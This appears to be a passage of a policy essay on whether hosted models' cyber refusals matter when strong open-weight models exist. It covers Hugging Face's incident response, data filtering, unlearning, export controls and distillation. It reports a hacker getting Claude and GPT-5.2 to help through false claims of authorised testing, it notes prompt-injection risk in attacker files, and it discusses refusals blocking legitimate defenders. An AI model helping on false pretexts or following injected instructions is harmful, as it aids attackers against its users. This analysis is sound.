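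Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models, so it had an interest in publicising this success. But it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was giving feedback to the providers.

In the OALABS case, a hacker got help from Claude and GPT-5.2 by falsely claiming to be doing authorised testing. Hugging Face had a legitimate reason for its requests, but hosted models blocked them. This contrast is uncomfortable for Anthropic and OpenAI. The two cases may have involved different models and filters, but together they show that safeguards can fail to stop attackers and can also block legitimate users.

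### What refusals cost defenders

Hugging Face complained that providers' guardrails blocked its investigation, while its attacker followed no usage policy. It had considered that the attacker might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one, but the attack came from models that OpenAI was testing. The case therefore doesn't show criminals using open weights to gain an advantage over defenders. Such an advantage is possible, though, since the CL-STA-1238 attackers were using GLM-5.2 by August.

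Even a fairly accurate filter can block many more requests from defenders than from attackers if defenders send most of the requests that contain exploit code. Suppose attackers send 100 of 10,000 such requests and defenders send the rest. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 10% of the defenders' will block 90 requests from attackers and 990 from defenders. A filter that can't tell the two groups apart would block about 8,910 requests from defenders to stop the same 90 from attackers.

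How much defenders lose from those 990 blocked requests depends on whether they have a good substitute, and the benefit of blocking the other 90 depends on whether attackers have one. Hugging Face lost little because GLM-5.2 was good enough at analysing logs. A refusal makes little difference to defenders or attackers when an open model does the task well, and more difference to both where hosted models are far ahead, as in writing complete browser exploits. Hugging Face's success with GLM-5.2 is therefore not enough to show that providers should relax their safeguards.

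An attacker can spend a week setting up an open model before attacking, while a defender may have only hours to find out what an intruder has taken. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models quickly. It advised other organisations to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

This advice is harder for a small organisation to follow. In the comments on Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be enough for a company without large servers. Another claimed that GLM-5.2 could do the job at a modest cost on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines. Neither offered test results.

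Defenders who use an AI agent to read an attacker's files also take some risk, because the files may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. GLM-5.2 is a reasonable choice in this respect, since it resisted the publicly known hijacking attacks in CAISI's tests.

### Does vetted access solve the problem?

Vetted access can help established organisations that apply before they need it. The provider checks who a customer is and then lifts some restrictions. OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, and Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its chemical and biological classifiers. A well-known company such as Hugging Face would presumably have been a strong applicant.

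But a programme that takes days to approve customers is of little use to a company already under attack. In its July account, Hugging Face doesn't mention whether it had applied for vetted access to any of the hosted models. A company in its position would need to arrange vetted access before an attack, just as it would need to have an open model ready, although vetted access requires much less hardware.

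Even with vetted access, defenders have to send their data outside their own systems. With an exemption, Hugging Face could have sent its logs to a hosted model, but the login details in them would have left its systems. Some organisations can't accept that during an investigation, so a self-hosted model is better for them even if the hosted one never refuses.

Attackers could also steal the login for a vetted account and use its relaxed safeguards to get help that ordinary users can't. The intruder at Hugging Face collected login details for its cloud services. Providers can reduce this risk by monitoring vetted accounts and keeping their exemptions narrow. For example, an incident-response team could be allowed to analyse malicious code but not to write new exploits. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because a good explanation of how an exploit works also helps someone reproduce it.

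Finally, providers have to decide whom to trust. A bank with a security department can prove its identity and purpose more easily than an independent researcher. Some defenders can't apply at all because the provider doesn't serve their country. A hospital in China, for example, would have to rely on a model such as GLM-5.2 no matter how good OpenAI's vetting was.

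## Will strong open alternatives keep coming?

Strong open-weight models will probably keep coming, but perhaps more slowly and with less hacking ability than their developers could have given them. In the second half of 2026, several Chinese developers delayed, weakened or withheld their newest models. China's government proposed export controls on large models, and the US government restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The substitution argument depends on a continuing supply of strong open models, because if they stopped improving while hosted ones advanced, refusals on hosted models would block more and more help that nobody could get elsewhere.

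### Chinese developers hold back

Z.ai took the mildest step, delaying GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety tests. Ding and Anderson report that it also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights. This gave some defenders a head start, but GLM-5.3 was still the best open model at hacking when Z.ai released it.

Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The Indian Express reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep its general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody had independently verified either figure when Moonshot announced them.

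If the score is the share of hacking tasks completed, Moonshot's measures doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still completes about nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered version does, and it did better than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier presumably includes hosted models such as Mythos 5. If so, Moonshot could release a model as good at hacking as the best hosted one without breaking from its aim. Such a release would remove most of the value of hosted models' refusals to help with hacking.

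Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Ding and Anderson give no scores for Hy4, so it is hard to tell how much difference this made. Alibaba took the strictest approach and launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so people can use the full model only through a host. Alibaba may have done this for commercial reasons, since a company can more easily charge for a model that nobody else can run.

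Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the export controls that China proposed on 16 October. The proposal can't fully explain Moonshot's decision. The company announced K3.1 Pro only eight days later, so it must have chosen the training data before the proposal, though it may have known what the government was planning. Some developers also say they are worried about misuse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would become great enough to do real harm.

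Someone intent on misuse needs only one good model, so the supply of strong open models depends on the least cautious of the capable developers. Caution at Tencent and Alibaba will make little difference if Z.ai or DeepSeek publishes a stronger model.

### Leaving data out of training

Refusal training teaches a model not to use knowledge it has. If a developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data, the model may never acquire that knowledge. In that case, someone who removes the model's refusals still has to collect suitable material and train the model on it before it can help them.

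Studies cited by Tse and colleagues support this distinction. In them, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training, and the filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. By contrast, a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. Researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

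*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering training data has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and that it seems most durable when developers remove material about a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data made little apparent difference to its biology scores, so the details of the filtering probably matter. One successful method also removed many harmless documents.

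It is unclear how well filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro's score of 81.0% suggests that a model can learn a lot about hacking from ordinary programming, or that Moonshot's filters missed relevant material. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain after an attacker fine-tuned the model, because Moonshot tested the model only as trained.

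GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that the reduction would last if a capable team tried to reverse it. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench in about two months by further training the same base model. Most criminals couldn't restore the abilities that K3.1 Pro lost, but a team with resources similar to Z.ai's probably could, and it could then publish the result for others to download.

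Tse and colleagues point out that even without further training, a filtered model can use dangerous information if someone supplies it in a prompt or through a search tool. Published exploit code is easy to find, and several of the 2026 attacks used known flaws. Filtering may therefore protect less against routine break-ins than against work that requires rare knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing dangerous material was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness.

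### What China's draft would control

China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of some, including AI systems that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and require licences for others, such as AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether either rule would cover a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3, which can do such work but wasn't built only for it.

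The restricted group also includes the weights of large models. A model would qualify if it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in certain respects.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) used Epoch AI's estimates to work out which models the draft rules would cover. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the size threshold. None of DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models did, although their next ones might. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft names no ranking body and ranking high on a single measure, such as the number of requests a model handles, might be enough.

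Whether a company would need a licence also depends on how the model reaches people abroad. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a covered model on foreign servers would count as an export, though companies that own those servers might get a licence automatically.

| How a covered model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft | Source |
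|---|---|---|
| Through an API or app | No control | Akin |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt | Akin |
| As newly published weights | Automatic authorisation may be available | Akin |
| On foreign servers that the Chinese company owns | Export; automatic licence possible | The Straits Times |
| On other foreign servers | Export; licence required | Akin |

How the draft treats newly published weights matters most to the substitution argument. The draft will change little if the ministry authorises every open release automatically, but if the ministry can withhold authorisation, it will be able to veto the publication of each new flagship model. Because the draft excludes APIs, it would also make hosting a model simpler than publishing its weights, which would favour models with system-level safeguards.

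The proposal could briefly increase the supply. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules are final, because weights that are already public would be exempt. They could also keep future models slightly below 2 trillion parameters.

The ministries accepted comments on the rules until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. However, one duty took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that this duty applies to licensing model weights for use abroad, but that registering is not the same as obtaining a licence.

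The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Despite the form and the draft, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November.

Accounts of the controls' purpose differ. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, the commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups. It also presented the changes as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Charles Li of TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees models' hacking abilities as strategic assets.

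A government's purpose in restricting models could affect which ones remain available. A government worried about misuse would focus on dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size. One that mainly wanted to keep its best technology from rivals might hold back a huge, harmless model but allow a smaller one that is good at hacking to be released abroad.

### American limits on computing power

The US government is restricting Chinese developers' access to the computing power they need to train new models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences when Chinese companies rent large amounts of it in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Operators that already provided such services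 have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect may not be visible before mid-February 2027.

Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if the company loses all access to foreign providers, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, so the worst case may not happen.

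A longer interval between releases would increase the lag. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. If it releases one every twelve months, the average is six months. Open models would then be another three months behind, if Moonshot were the only important supplier and each new model came as close to the frontier as before. In the earlier network example, with 100 attempts a month, hosted refusals would prevent about 96 more attacks during those three months. The real effect is smaller because other developers also release models. For example, on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size.

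The US government could also act against the finished models. The Straits Times lists potential US sanctions among the pressures on Chinese AI companies. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would prevent companies such as Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. It would do little to stop criminals, who could get copies elsewhere, and nothing to stop the Chinese-speaking attackers in the 2026 cases.

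### Learning from hosted models

Protecting hosted models may also slow open ones directly, because some Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train a Qwen model. Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors.

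The American accusations became more serious in 2026. In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. In September, according to The Business Times, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI has also accused people connected to Moonshot of distillation.

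Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* reports that Anthropic describes networks of accounts that used false identities, stolen bank cards and stolen API keys to get access to Claude. If that is accurate, somebody went to great trouble to collect Claude's answers. But neither that effort nor the number of exchanges shows how much any particular model learned from those answers.

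Reuters provides more independent evidence that the practice is widespread. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, with the Chinese government's encouragement. But openly published research on Qwen doesn't prove the claim about Kimi K3.

Moonshot rejects that claim and told China's *National Business Daily* in July that K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture. This could be true even if the company also used Claude's answers, since better design and better training data can both improve a model. NDTV reports that Chinese officials, in talks with the US Commerce Department the same month, defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete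 commitments.

American companies' countermeasures appear to have had some effect. One of The Business Times' sources said better safeguards against distillation were partly why Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Another said they had slowed Moonshot too. Both sources are anonymous, and the effect of the safeguards cannot be separated from other causes of delay, such as the chip shortage.

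A hosted safeguard that denies training data to open developers can make the next open model less capable. The earlier formula leaves out this benefit because it treats the open model's ability as fixed. If Anthropic stopped filtering requests for exploits because GLM-5.3 could already write some, it would give other developers material for training a better model.

Refusals alone can't provide this protection, because most of what a developer wants to copy is ordinary help with programming or reasoning. A company has to recognise suspicious patterns across many accounts and block the accounts involved.

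The benefit is limited because developers can switch to another company's model or train again on answers they already have. According to The Business Times, a source said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

GLM-5.3 is a more important counterexample because it came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, even though Z.ai is very unlikely to have collected many answers from a model with such restricted access. Blocking distillation may somewhat delay open models' progress at hacking, but their developers can evidently make large gains without copying the best model.

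### Published weights stay public

A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

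The hacking ability available to the public therefore depends on the best model ever published, even if newer ones are weaker. If every developer filtered its next model down to 40% on ExploitBench, attackers could still use GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. Moonshot's restraint with K3.1 Pro, the Chinese draft and the American chip rule can all slow further gains in open models' abilities, but can't reverse past gains. The Decoder reports that the UK's AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

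Hosts and sites such as Hugging Face can still make a published model harder to get, but this doesn't affect a group that already has the weights and the hardware to run them. A developer can also publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

An old model can become more dangerous as people build better tools around it or train it further, so Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They also want developers, before publishing the weights, to test what an attacker could get from the model by altering it. This is stricter than Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier.

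If no stronger open model appeared after December 2026, refusals by hosted models would still prevent little harm on tasks that GLM-5.3 already does well, at least until defenders fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. Refusing harder tasks, such as taking over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, would remain useful as long as no open model could do them.
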